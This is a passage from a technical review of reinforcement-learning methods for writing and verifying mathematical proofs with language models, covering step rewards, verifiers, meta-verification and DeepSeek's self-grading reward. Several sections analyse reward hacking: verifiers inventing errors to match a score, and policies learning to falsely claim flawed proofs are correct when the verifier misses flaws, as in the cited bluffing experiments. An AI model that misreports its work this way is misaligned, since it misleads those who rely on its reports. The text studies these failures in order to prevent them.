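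LeanPRM's labels come from Lean, so they need no human annotators. Claude models wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a step in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code worked. The first step that Lean rejected and every step after it were labelled wrong. Another model call was meant to filter out cases where the error was only in the Lean code. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

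The filter was far from perfect. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 supposedly wrong steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. Even so, training on these labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy on whole solutions in Hard2Verify from 37.1 to 72.8, while the same training on Lightman and colleagues' human labels raised it to 63.1. The untrained model probably scored below 50 because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

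Although this verifier labels every step, it is itself trained with one reward for its whole response:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised × share of wrong steps recognised) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right)

This formula is for flawed proofs, and because it multiplies the two shares, a verifier that gives every step the same label gets no credit for steps. In the proof about p² − 1, the labels mark steps 3 to 6 as wrong. A verifier that flags only step 3 recognises one of the four, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3, or 0.475. It would get the same reward for flagging only step 6, so the formula doesn't specifically reward finding where the proof first goes wrong.

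### Passing a proof only if every step passes

The simplest way to turn a grader's step labels into one score is to accept a proof only if every step passes. Mahdavi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary whole-proof grading on 429 human-graded proofs from ProofBench, counting scores of 6 or 7 as correct. GPT-OSS-120B was the grader for both methods. For the step-based method, it divided each proof into steps, then judged each step with the full proof as context.

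| Method | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Every step must pass | 89.4% | 36.4% | 85.1% |

These figures imply that, for every 100 correct proofs in the set, whole-proof grading accepted about 79 correct proofs and 28 flawed ones, while step-based grading accepted 36 correct proofs and 4 flawed ones. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that step-based judgement does not improve performance, though they mention that Guo and colleagues reported better results with similar methods.

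The stricter method may be more useful for training than its accuracy suggests, because it removed most of the false acceptances. But it also rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct proofs. Long correct proofs are the most likely to be rejected, because each step adds another chance of a false rejection. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept only 36% of correct 20-step proofs.

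### Giving each step its own reward

Xie and colleagues went further and rewarded each step separately. They first had a model judge every step in 1,000 solutions that another model, with 8 billion parameters, had written for mathematics problems with known answers. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with wrong answers. A single score for the whole solution, based on its final answer, rewards those wrong steps and penalizes those right ones.

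Their method starts with a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 attempted the problem several times, and the researchers used the known answer to separate the correct solutions from the flawed ones. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote the rubric, which lists recommended steps, common mistakes and optional insights. During training, GPT-OSS-20B identifies which items apply to an attempt and the step where each one occurs.

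Each type of item has a fixed budget: 0.8 for recommended steps, −1.0 for mistakes and 1.0 for insights. The credit for one item is the budget divided by the number of items of that type, so a longer list doesn't earn more in total. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

step credit = sum of the credits for all items assigned to that step

step advantage = (step credit − mean) / standard deviation

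token advantage = outcome advantage + step advantage

The mean and standard deviation for a step come from the steps with the same number in all attempts, leaving out attempts where the judge assigned no item to that step. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage, based on whether the final answer is right and, with a small weight, on the format. It doesn't include the rubric credits, so errors by the rubric judge cannot distort the comparison of answers.

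For example, suppose an attempt with a wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −0.58. If one of its steps has a step advantage of +1, the tokens in that step get a total advantage of +0.42 and become more probable, even though the attempt failed. Tokens in a step with a step advantage of −1 get a total of −1.58.

The researchers tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks, all graded by final answer. Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues' method of grading whole solutions, used the same rubrics and judge as the tested method. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewarded only the final answer.

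| Training reward | Average score, 8B model | Average score, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric rewards for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

With the larger model, nearly all of the advantage of step rewards over whole-solution rubrics came from two benchmarks where the model had only one attempt per problem. On the other four, the difference was less than a point. In a separate test on programming problems, step rewards beat whole-solution rubrics by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

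Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning in solutions to the 2025 AIME. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with step rewards gave 14 right answers in 30 solutions, and a language-model judge found no wrong steps in any of the 14. The version trained with whole-solution rubrics gave 12 right answers in 29 readable solutions, and the judge found no wrong steps in 10 of the 12. These samples are too small to show much. The evidence on repetition is stronger because it comes from 960 attempts by each model. The model trained with whole-solution rubrics kept restarting or rechecking its work in 48.1% of attempts, compared with 26.5% for the model trained with step rewards.

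Comparing steps across attempts was essential. Without it, the smaller model's average score fell to 56.8, because the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step that received all the credit. Combining the answer and rubric advantages into one reward before distributing it among the steps, instead of keeping them separate, lowered the average by only half a point.

### Would step rewards work for proofs?

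Step rewards could give credit for much of the correct work in failed proofs. In Hard2Verify, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. An all-or-nothing score would have given the other 68 no credit.

With enough attempts, a whole-proof score can still reinforce good steps that also appear in failed proofs. The last line of the proof about p² − 1, for example, will also appear in correct proofs, and the reinforcement it gets there can outweigh the penalty it gets in failed ones. Step rewards therefore mainly speed up learning, especially on hard problems with few or no successful attempts.

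However, step rewards require the grader to locate errors correctly. If it marks step 4 of the example as the first error when the error is in step 3, training reinforces the false claim in step 3. With one score for the whole proof, this mistake makes no difference, because the proof fails either way. GPT-5 classified whole solutions in Hard2Verify with about 90% balanced accuracy but scored only 71 to 77 at locating the first error, so such mistakes would be common even with a strong grader. They would also be numerous, because a batch of 1,024 proofs, the size used for QED-Nano, would require more than 9,000 step judgements at Hard2Verify's average of about nine steps per proof.

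Xie and colleagues found that their method could tolerate a fair amount of error from the judge that assigns rubric items to steps. When the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and human annotators both assigned a rubric item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with a much smaller model lowered the average score by only 1.5 points. However, the other part of the advantage came from a reliable check of the final answer throughout training. With proofs, a language model would have to judge both the outcome and the steps.

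It is also unclear where a step begins. Xie and colleagues told the policy to write numbered headings and compared steps by number, which works only if different attempts divide the proof in similar ways. Suppose a rubric for the p² − 1 problem has four recommended steps worth 0.2 each. In one attempt, step 1 factorises the expression and step 2 notes that both factors are even. In another, step 1 does both. The credits for step 1 are 0.2 and 0.4, so if these are the only two attempts, the step advantages are −1 and +1. Training then discourages a correct factorisation because step 1 contains nothing else. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pack several operations into one step. They expect this to make the reward less precise without increasing it, but in this example it increases the reward.

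Other definitions of a step do not solve the problem. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) criticises prompted headings as too rigid and divides the text using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) limits each step to fewer than five dependencies on other statements. That prevents very large steps but not a long series of trivial ones.

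Adding trivial steps can raise a proof's total reward if the algorithm sums the rewards for each step, as in the standard approach described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit. If the grader assumes that earlier steps are correct, the six-step proof gets five rewards of +1 and one of −1, for a total of +4. Ten more lines of routine algebra would raise this to +14 without repairing the error. Rubrics with a fixed number of points offer some protection, because a line that satisfies no item adds nothing to the score. Scoring the proof by its worst step would completely remove the incentive to add trivial steps, but the policy would again receive only one score for the whole proof.

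The leading proof systems with published training methods use whole-proof scores. Qu and colleagues treat the total from the marking scheme as an outcome reward, and the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 also gives each proof a single score. OpenAI and Google have not published how they train their models to write proofs. No published experiment seems to have used separate step rewards to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave this use of their verifiers to future work. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) does use step-level feedback in training for proofs written in Lean, because Lean can identify exactly which command failed.

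## Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 describes the errors it finds in a proof and then scores it, using one general rubric for all problems instead of a marking scheme for each. Shao and colleagues point out that people can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution, and that open problems don't have one. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, and the first version of its reward had a loophole.

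### Problems, proofs and expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving site. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and often wrong, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs from different fields, though the paper doesn't give the sample's size.

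The rubric gives a proof a score of 1 if it is complete and justifies every step, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details, and 0 if it contains a fatal error or a severe gap. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result correctly to score 1.

This rule matters because language models sometimes cite theorems that are hard to find and may not exist. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the task was to show that certain greatest common divisors are exactly the divisors of some integer. The model cited a theorem "by E.J. Cohn" that was almost exactly the statement it had to prove.

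### A right score for the wrong reason

The first version of the verifier's reward was the product of two numbers. The format reward is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase for its evaluation and a score in a box, and 0 otherwise. The score reward measures how close the verifier came to the expert:

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If the experts gave a proof 0, a prediction of 0 earns a reward of 1, a prediction of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a prediction of 1 earns 0. This formula favours the middle score when the verifier is unsure. Suppose a proof has a 45% chance of deserving 0, a 10% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 45% chance of deserving 1. Predicting 0.5 earns 0.55 on average, while predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.50, so 0.5 is the best prediction even though it is the least likely score.

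Neither number depends on whether the reported errors exist, which leaves a loophole. Step 3 of the flawed proof about p² − 1 from the previous section is the false claim that p − 1 is always a multiple of 4. Suppose the experts scored this proof 0. The verifier earns the full reward if it identifies the error in step 3 and predicts 0. It also earns the full reward if it accepts step 3 but predicts 0 because it wrongly objects to step 5, saying that three consecutive integers need not include a multiple of 3. GRPO would reinforce both analyses equally.

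A verifier could therefore learn to recognise bad proofs by their style or length and then generate made-up criticisms. A policy trained on its scores could raise its reward by changing the style of its proofs. The made-up criticisms would also mislead any model that used them to repair its proof.

Models often reject a flawed proof without giving an adequate reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, which experts had annotated in detail. On average, the models rejected 57.5% of the flawed proofs. When their reasons also had to agree with the experts' annotations, the figure fell by 12.3 points, so about one in five correct rejections lacked an adequate reason. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the figure fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Some of the inadequate reasons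 were incomplete rather than invented. Another language model compared the reasons with the annotations, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by checking the verifier's criticisms, a step they call meta-verification. After training a first verifier, they had experts rate its analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, using the same kind of reward as before. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, but it does not have to solve the problem or grade the proof itself.

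An analysis gets 1 if all the errors it reports are real, it describes them accurately, and the score it gives the proof matches them. It gets 0 if all the reported errors are unfounded, and 0.5 otherwise. An analysis that reports no errors passes this check even if the proof is obviously wrong.

The meta-verifier's rating then multiplies the verifier's reward:

verifier reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification rating

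For the proof about p² − 1, with an expert score of 0 and a correct format, the rewards would be as follows.

| What the analysis reports | Predicted score | Score reward | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim in step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an invented error in step 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The false claim and the invented error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The false claim, as a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
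| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The meta-verifier penalises invented errors, and the expert score penalises missed ones. The reward in the last row is zero only because an expert has already scored the proof.

The researchers then trained the verifier on both tasks, so that one model could grade proofs and check analyses. On held-out proofs, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also part of the training reward, produced these ratings, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it overrates. The verifier could also have raised its average by reporting fewer errors, but it would then have scored more flawed proofs too highly, and its accuracy would probably have fallen. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings of the higher-rated analyses.

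Kong and colleagues provide more independent evidence. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on 94 held-out proofs, measuring only its verdicts. Each row below adds to the method in the row above, except the third, which replaces the second row's reward.

| Training | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
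| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More proofs with expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding good reasons raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs by 4.8 percentage points without lowering the acceptance rate for correct ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so this is a difference of fewer than five. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, Kong and colleagues' is given the experts' annotations, so it can penalise an analysis for missing an error. This may be why verdicts improved in their experiment but not in DeepSeek's.

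The mix of training proofs mattered at least as much as the reward. The difficult proofs that Kong and colleagues chose for extra annotation were mostly flawed, and training on them made the verifier reject too many correct proofs. To balance the training set, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted.

### Labelling new proofs without people

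As the policy improves, it writes proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needs labelled examples of them. Shao and colleagues first helped their experts by giving them several verifier analyses of each proof. They noticed that more analyses were more likely to reveal a real error, and that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. This suggested a way to label proofs automatically:

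1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, the model runs m meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of them support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported error survives the checks, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

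The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. Suppose they are 5, 3 and 2.

| Proof | Scores in the five analyses | Confirmed analyses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | All three that report errors | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | None | 1 |
| C | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | All three that report errors | None |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | None to check | 1 |

Labelling proof A takes 14 responses: five analyses and nine checks. The label becomes a training target for a single analysis, so the next verifier can learn to reach the same result in one attempt.

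Proof C almost certainly has a flaw, but only one confirmed analysis gives it the lowest score, 0, and the procedure requires two to label it 0. The procedure doesn't label it 0.5 either, although two confirmed analyses support that score. The proof is left out of the training data unless an expert scores it.

Proof D may be correct, or it may contain an error that all five analyses missed. Meta-verification cannot detect such an error because there is no criticism to check. If the proof is flawed, it enters the training data with a label of 1, and training rewards the verifier for accepting it.

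The procedure is most likely to label a flawed proof as correct when the verifier rarely finds the error. Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a fatal error, independently of the others, and that the checks confirm every real error and reject every invented one. With five analyses and k = 2, the procedure labels the proof as flawed 47% of the time, leaves it unlabelled 36% of the time, and labels it as correct 17% of the time. If the chance of finding the error is only 5%, it labels the proof as correct 77% of the time. Using 64 analyses would lower this to about 4% if they were independent, but repeated analyses by one model often miss the same errors.

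In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figures.

### Checking how an analysis reads

Yang and colleagues at Peking University also check the verifier's reasoning, but not its mathematics. Their paper, which first appeared in February 2026 under the name Proof-RM, describes verifiers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They trained these verifiers on examples that each contained a problem, a proof and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

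To get a wide range of mistakes, the researchers combined three main sources of competition problems with four language models and several ways of producing a proof. A model might write a proof from scratch, rephrase a reference solution, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed from a reference solution. They call each combination of source, model and method a slice.

Three models gave five verdicts on every proof, and the researchers kept only proofs for which all five agreed. Human reviewers then checked about 30 proofs from each slice of the data over three rounds, with stricter requirements each time. If the reviewers agreed with fewer than 90% of the models' verdicts by the final round, the researchers discarded the whole slice. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final dataset, which also includes some human-written proofs, has 20,904 examples.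 This checking took less than 100 hours, while the researchers estimate that checking every proof would have taken at least 1,200.

Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In one rejected slice, where DeepSeek-V3.1 had filled in missing steps, people agreed with only half of the 18 unanimous verdicts they checked. Only 4 of the 11 slices made by filling in steps passed the audit, compared with 8 of the 10 in which models wrote proofs from scratch. The filled-in proofs tend to contain errors that are harder to notice, so the audit removed many of the examples that would have been most useful if labelled correctly. DeepSeek's procedure may have a similar effect when it discards uncertain proofs.

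During training, the verifier earned a reward only for the right verdict. It sometimes reached that verdict through repetitive or broken text, such as a long series of remarks about whether to write "True" or "False". Rewarding these responses made such text more common, and training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model, the fluency judge, read the verifier's response without seeing the problem or the proof. If the judge found loops, irrelevant insertions or an abrupt conclusion, the reward became 0. In one sample from training, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses.

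The fluency judge keeps training stable, but an invented error passes if the verifier describes it fluently. One of the paper's examples of a successful verdict contains such an error. The proof concerns a game in which players write S or O in a row of squares, and it claims without justification that the second player can always build a "trap". The trained verifier correctly rejected the proof and identified this gap, but it also wrongly complained that the proof had not defined "trap". Under DeepSeek's rules for meta-verification, this analysis should get 0.5 because only one of its two criticisms is sound.

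A second source of instability was the length of the responses. Early in training, the verifier often accepted proofs in a few lines, while its rejections were longer because they had to explain an error. Standard GRPO gives every response the same total weight in an update, so each token in a short response has more influence. DAPO, the variant mentioned earlier, gives every token the same weight, so long responses dominate. Yang and colleagues used a mixture, which they call balanced token weighting:

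token weight = 0.6 × GRPO weight + 0.4 × DAPO weight

Suppose a group has only two responses, an acceptance of 200 tokens and a rejection of 1,800.

| Method | Total weight of the acceptance | Total weight of the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DAPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Balanced | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With GRPO weights, the verifier's reasoning shrank to almost nothing even though its reward looked good. With DAPO weights, the responses became very long and repetitive. A mixture of the two avoided both problems for more than 300 training steps.

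The figures below give the accuracy of each verifier's verdicts before and after training.

| Size | Yang and colleagues' test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6 → 76.8 | 70.8 → 75.7 | 59.3 → 67.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 → 79.0 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 59.8 → 68.5 |
| 32 billion | 72.5 → 82.4 | 70.2 → 81.3 | 56.9 → 69.4 |

Training improved every model on every test. On the researchers' own test set of 141 correct and 97 flawed proofs, the largest model beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two of the models that had supplied its labels, by almost 8 points. The paper's breakdown by type of error implies that the smallest verifier rejected about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from 44% before training, so as a training grader it would still reward more than two in five of them. Yang and colleagues tested their verifier at choosing the best of several proofs, but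 they did not use it to train a proof writer.

### Does the verifier keep ahead of the policy?

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek retrained the verifier in rounds to keep up with the improving policy. In each round, they first trained the verifier, then used it as the starting point for a policy that they trained to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's verification and proof-writing skills, and it trained on new labels for the policy's proofs.

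Updating the verifier is probably better than leaving it fixed. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares the two approaches in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model continues to train on the problems it has to solve. A frozen verifier's error rate rose as the other model improved. Updating both models made the error rate fall and gave better performance on all five benchmarks. The size of the benefit may differ in DeepSeek's long training runs on written proofs.

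Getting better at writing proofs may not make a model better at checking them. Kong and colleagues compared both skills in eleven models on 31 doctoral-exam problems. Better writers tended to reject more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer correct ones (−0.49). The researchers also classified the errors that GPT-5.5 made and missed. Faulty reasoning and incomplete or badly structured arguments accounted for 30% of its failures when writing proofs, but for 88% of the flawed proofs it accepted. A model that avoids an error in its own proofs may therefore still miss it in someone else's.

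If the policy and the verifier share a starting point, they may also share blind spots. This is a real concern because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most models judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. Automatic labelling could then preserve a blind spot, because the verifier's own analyses determine the labels.

Shao and colleagues publish little that would settle the question. They do not report the verifier's accuracy after each round, its rate of false acceptances on the policy's new proofs, or a comparison with a frozen verifier. They used the final verifier to judge their comparison with other models on 91 competition-style problems, so any errors it misses would not show up in the results. Experts graded the system's competition proofs, and those for fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. This is encouraging evidence about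 the final model, but it covers a few dozen problems at most and does not show how far ahead the verifier was during training.

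## Rewarding a model for grading its own proofs

A policy that can find the flaws in its own proof can repair them before it finishes, without help from a separate verifier. At first, when Shao and colleagues asked their policy to prove a statement and grade the proof in one response, it tended to grade the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The policy could repair a proof once another model had listed the errors, so its main weakness was judging its own work.

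If the reward depends only on the proof, the policy earns no extra reward for reporting a flaw in it. Shao and colleagues therefore also rewarded the policy for grading its own proof accurately.

### A proof and a grade in one response

During training, the policy writes a proof and then an analysis of it, which ends with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 under the verifier's rubric. The prompt includes this rubric and warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" It describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution presented as correct, but allows the policy to submit a solution with unresolved problems if the policy reports them.

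The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification rates the self-analysis by checking whether the errors it reports are real. The reward combines the two:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-grading reward)

self-grading reward = (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × analysis quality

The format term works the same way as in the verifier's reward, but the verifier scores the proof instead of an expert. Shao and colleagues argue that the best strategy under this reward is to find and fix as many errors as possible before giving the final response, because fixing a proof can bring a higher reward than honestly reporting its errors.

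### What each combination earns

The earlier flawed proof that 24 divides p² − 1 falsely claims that p − 1 is always a multiple of 4. Suppose the verifier gives it 0. If the policy identifies the false claim in its analysis and also gives the proof 0, the response earns 0.24. If the policy calls every step valid and gives the proof 1, the response earns nothing. The table shows these and other cases, all with a correct format.

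| Verifier's score | Self-score | Analysis quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, because of an invented error | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The false claim in the last row gets full marks for analysis quality because it contains no reported errors. Its reward is zero only because the claim doesn't match the verifier's score.

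With these weights, a proof that the verifier scores higher always earns more reward than one it scores lower, however well the policy grades either. A correct proof earns at least 0.76, a half-credit proof between 0.38 and 0.62, and a fatally flawed one at most 0.24. The policy therefore can't gain by writing bad proofs that are easy to grade.

The self-grading term has its largest effect on problems that the policy cannot solve. Suppose all four attempts at a problem get 0 from the verifier. With the proof score alone, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. If the self-evaluation in one attempt reports the flaw and the other three rate their proofs correct, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and the standard GRPO formula gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. These are the same advantages as for one correct proof among four, because dividing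 by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. The policy learns to report flaws, but training also reinforces the flawed proof before the report, because every token in a response has the same advantage.

This side effect disappears if another attempt succeeds. With rewards of 1, 0.24, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.68, −0.17, −0.76 and −0.76. The policy then moves away from the flawed proof with the honest grade, but much less than from the two with false claims.

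### When admitting a flaw pays

The rewards above depend on the verifier finding the flaw. A simple calculation, which Shao and colleagues do not make, shows how good the verifier has to be for honesty to pay. Suppose that a proof has a fatal flaw and that the policy has noticed it. The verifier catches the flaw with probability q and gives the proof 0. Otherwise it misses the flaw and gives the proof 1. Suppose also that an admission describes the flaw accurately, so that its analysis quality is 1. The average rewards are:

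claiming correctness: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

admitting the flaw: q × 0.24 + (1 − q) × 0.76

When the verifier misses the flaw, admitting it earns only 0.76, because a self-score of 0 is as far as possible from the verifier's 1. Admission earns a higher average reward than a false claim of correctness only if q, the probability that the verifier catches the flaw, is greater than one half. At q = 0.9, admission earns 0.29 on average and a false claim 0.10. At q = 0.3, admission earns 0.60 and a false claim 0.70.

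Changing the self-grading reward's weight of 0.24 would not move this threshold. The proof earns the same score whichever grade the policy gives it, so the choice of grade affects only the self-grading reward, which is based on agreement with the verifier. A larger weight increases what the policy gains from grading honestly when the verifier is good, or loses when it is bad.

Two of the assumptions overstate the reward for honesty. First, an admission has to describe the flaw accurately, while a claim of correctness needs no such evidence. If half-right criticism lowers the analysis quality to 0.5, admission earns more reward only when q exceeds two-thirds. Second, the policy often cannot tell for certain whether its proof is flawed. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance of a fatal flaw, and the verifier catches 80% of such flaws and accepts all correct proofs. The verifier then gives the proof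 0 only 48% of the time, so claiming correctness earns the policy more expected reward, even though by its own estimate the proof is probably wrong.

The self-grading term therefore trains the policy to predict the verifier's score, which encourages honesty only where the verifier is reliable. The models Kong and colleagues tested averaged only slightly above the one-half threshold, and an average hides large differences between errors. A policy could learn to admit errors that the verifier usually catches, such as a missing case, and to claim that a proof is correct when it contains an error the verifier tends to miss.

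### Experiments on bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a similar choice in a simpler setting. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), which a program checks. If it answers "correct", it receives the reward without any check, so it is always rewarded for calling a buggy function correct.

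Let b be the payment for the unchecked answer, r the payment for a valid counterexample, and p the fraction of the model's counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy function, the bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average. Since GRPO reinforces attempts that earn more than the group average, the model should stay honest if

pr / b > 1

One of the code models started with p = 0.735. If the reward for a valid counterexample is 1, the formula predicts that the model will learn to bluff once the reward for the unchecked answer exceeds 0.735.

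Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions, measuring p before reinforcement learning. They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant test cases at the end. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Many runs that started below 1 did, but some that started just below it recovered because the model got better at producing valid evidence. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs of runs that began below the threshold, five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

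DeepSeek's reward fits the same formula if a false claim is rewarded when the verifier misses the flaw and an admission is rewarded when the verifier catches it. The ratio is then q / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the verifier catches the flaw, and it exceeds 1 when q is above one half. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments the model could raise p by practising, whereas a policy that grades its own proofs can improve its analyses without making the verifier catch more flaws. If the policy's errors become subtler, q may fall until the researchers retrain the verifier.

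Honesty can also fall at first in runs that start slightly above the threshold, because learning to answer "correct" on correct functions also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. With a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover. When one of these models trained only on buggy functions, its honesty did not fall this way, but it soon called every correct function buggy. Something similar could happen with proofs if a policy first learns to give itself full marks on easy problems, where it is usually right. A verifier that catches slightly more than half of the flaws might then be too weak, at least early in training.

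Raising the reward for the honest answer can also make a model worse at recognising correct work. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training.

In the logic task, the collapsed models still represented the difference between true and false claims, even though their answers no longer distinguished them. The researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, and it could still tell true claims from false ones after the collapse. The activations of a policy that falsely claims its proof is correct may similarly contain evidence of the flaw, though nobody seems to have tested this for written proofs.

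The experiments differ greatly from training on olympiad proofs. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps on small logic puzzles, short Python functions and school-level mathematics. When an answer needed evidence, a program could check that evidence exactly, and no language model graded a written argument. Most of the estimated thresholds also rest on one or two runs at each end. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the step in standard GRPO that divides advantages by the standard deviation, and they note that including it moves the threshold. The value of one half for DeepSeek's reward is therefore approximate, but a verifier that misses most flaws of a particular kind will still tend to reward false claims about them.

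### Refining a proof by self-grading

Self-grades are also useful after training. Hard problems can need more reasoning than fits in one response, which DeepSeek limited to 128,000 tokens. The policy may detect that its proof is incomplete but have no tokens left to repair it. Shao and colleagues then give it the problem again, along with its previous proof and its analysis of that proof, and ask for a better version. They repeat this until the policy gives its proof a score of 1 or reaches a fixed limit on attempts.

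This process ends early when the model wrongly judges its proof to be correct, so a policy that always gives itself full marks would never revise anything. Wrongly reporting an error usually just leads to another attempt.

The researchers tested the method on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO, with 32 independent runs per problem and up to eight attempts in each run. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially when more attempts were allowed. The researchers also had the policy use its own scores to choose the best of its 32 final proofs for each problem, and the chosen proofs scored well above the average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the policy can reliably tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

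That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because their final verifier graded the proofs. The self-grading reward had trained the policy to agree with a verifier from the same series, so the policy may choose proofs with errors that the final verifier also misses.

### Searching through many proofs

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search, in which the final policy wrote proofs and analysed them in separate responses.

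1. The model writes 64 proofs of the statement and 64 independent analyses of each proof.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each one with 8 of its analyses, preferring those that report errors.
3. For each pair, the model writes a new proof that tries to fix the reported errors, and the new proofs join the pool.
4. The search repeats the second and third steps until one proof passes all 64 of its checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

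Each round produces up to 512 new proofs. If each proof gets 64 analyses, a round takes more than 33,000 responses, and a full search for a single problem takes more than half a million.

Refining a proof from several analyses has an advantage over refining it from one self-grade, because different analyses may find different errors and the search doesn't stop just because the model once overlooked a flaw. But the search ranks proofs by these separate analyses, not by the grade the policy gives its own proof, so a good result is evidence of the model's skill as a verifier and only indirectly supports the self-grading reward.

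### Who graded the results

Mathematical experts graded the best proofs from the search for the 2025 IMO, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), and the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
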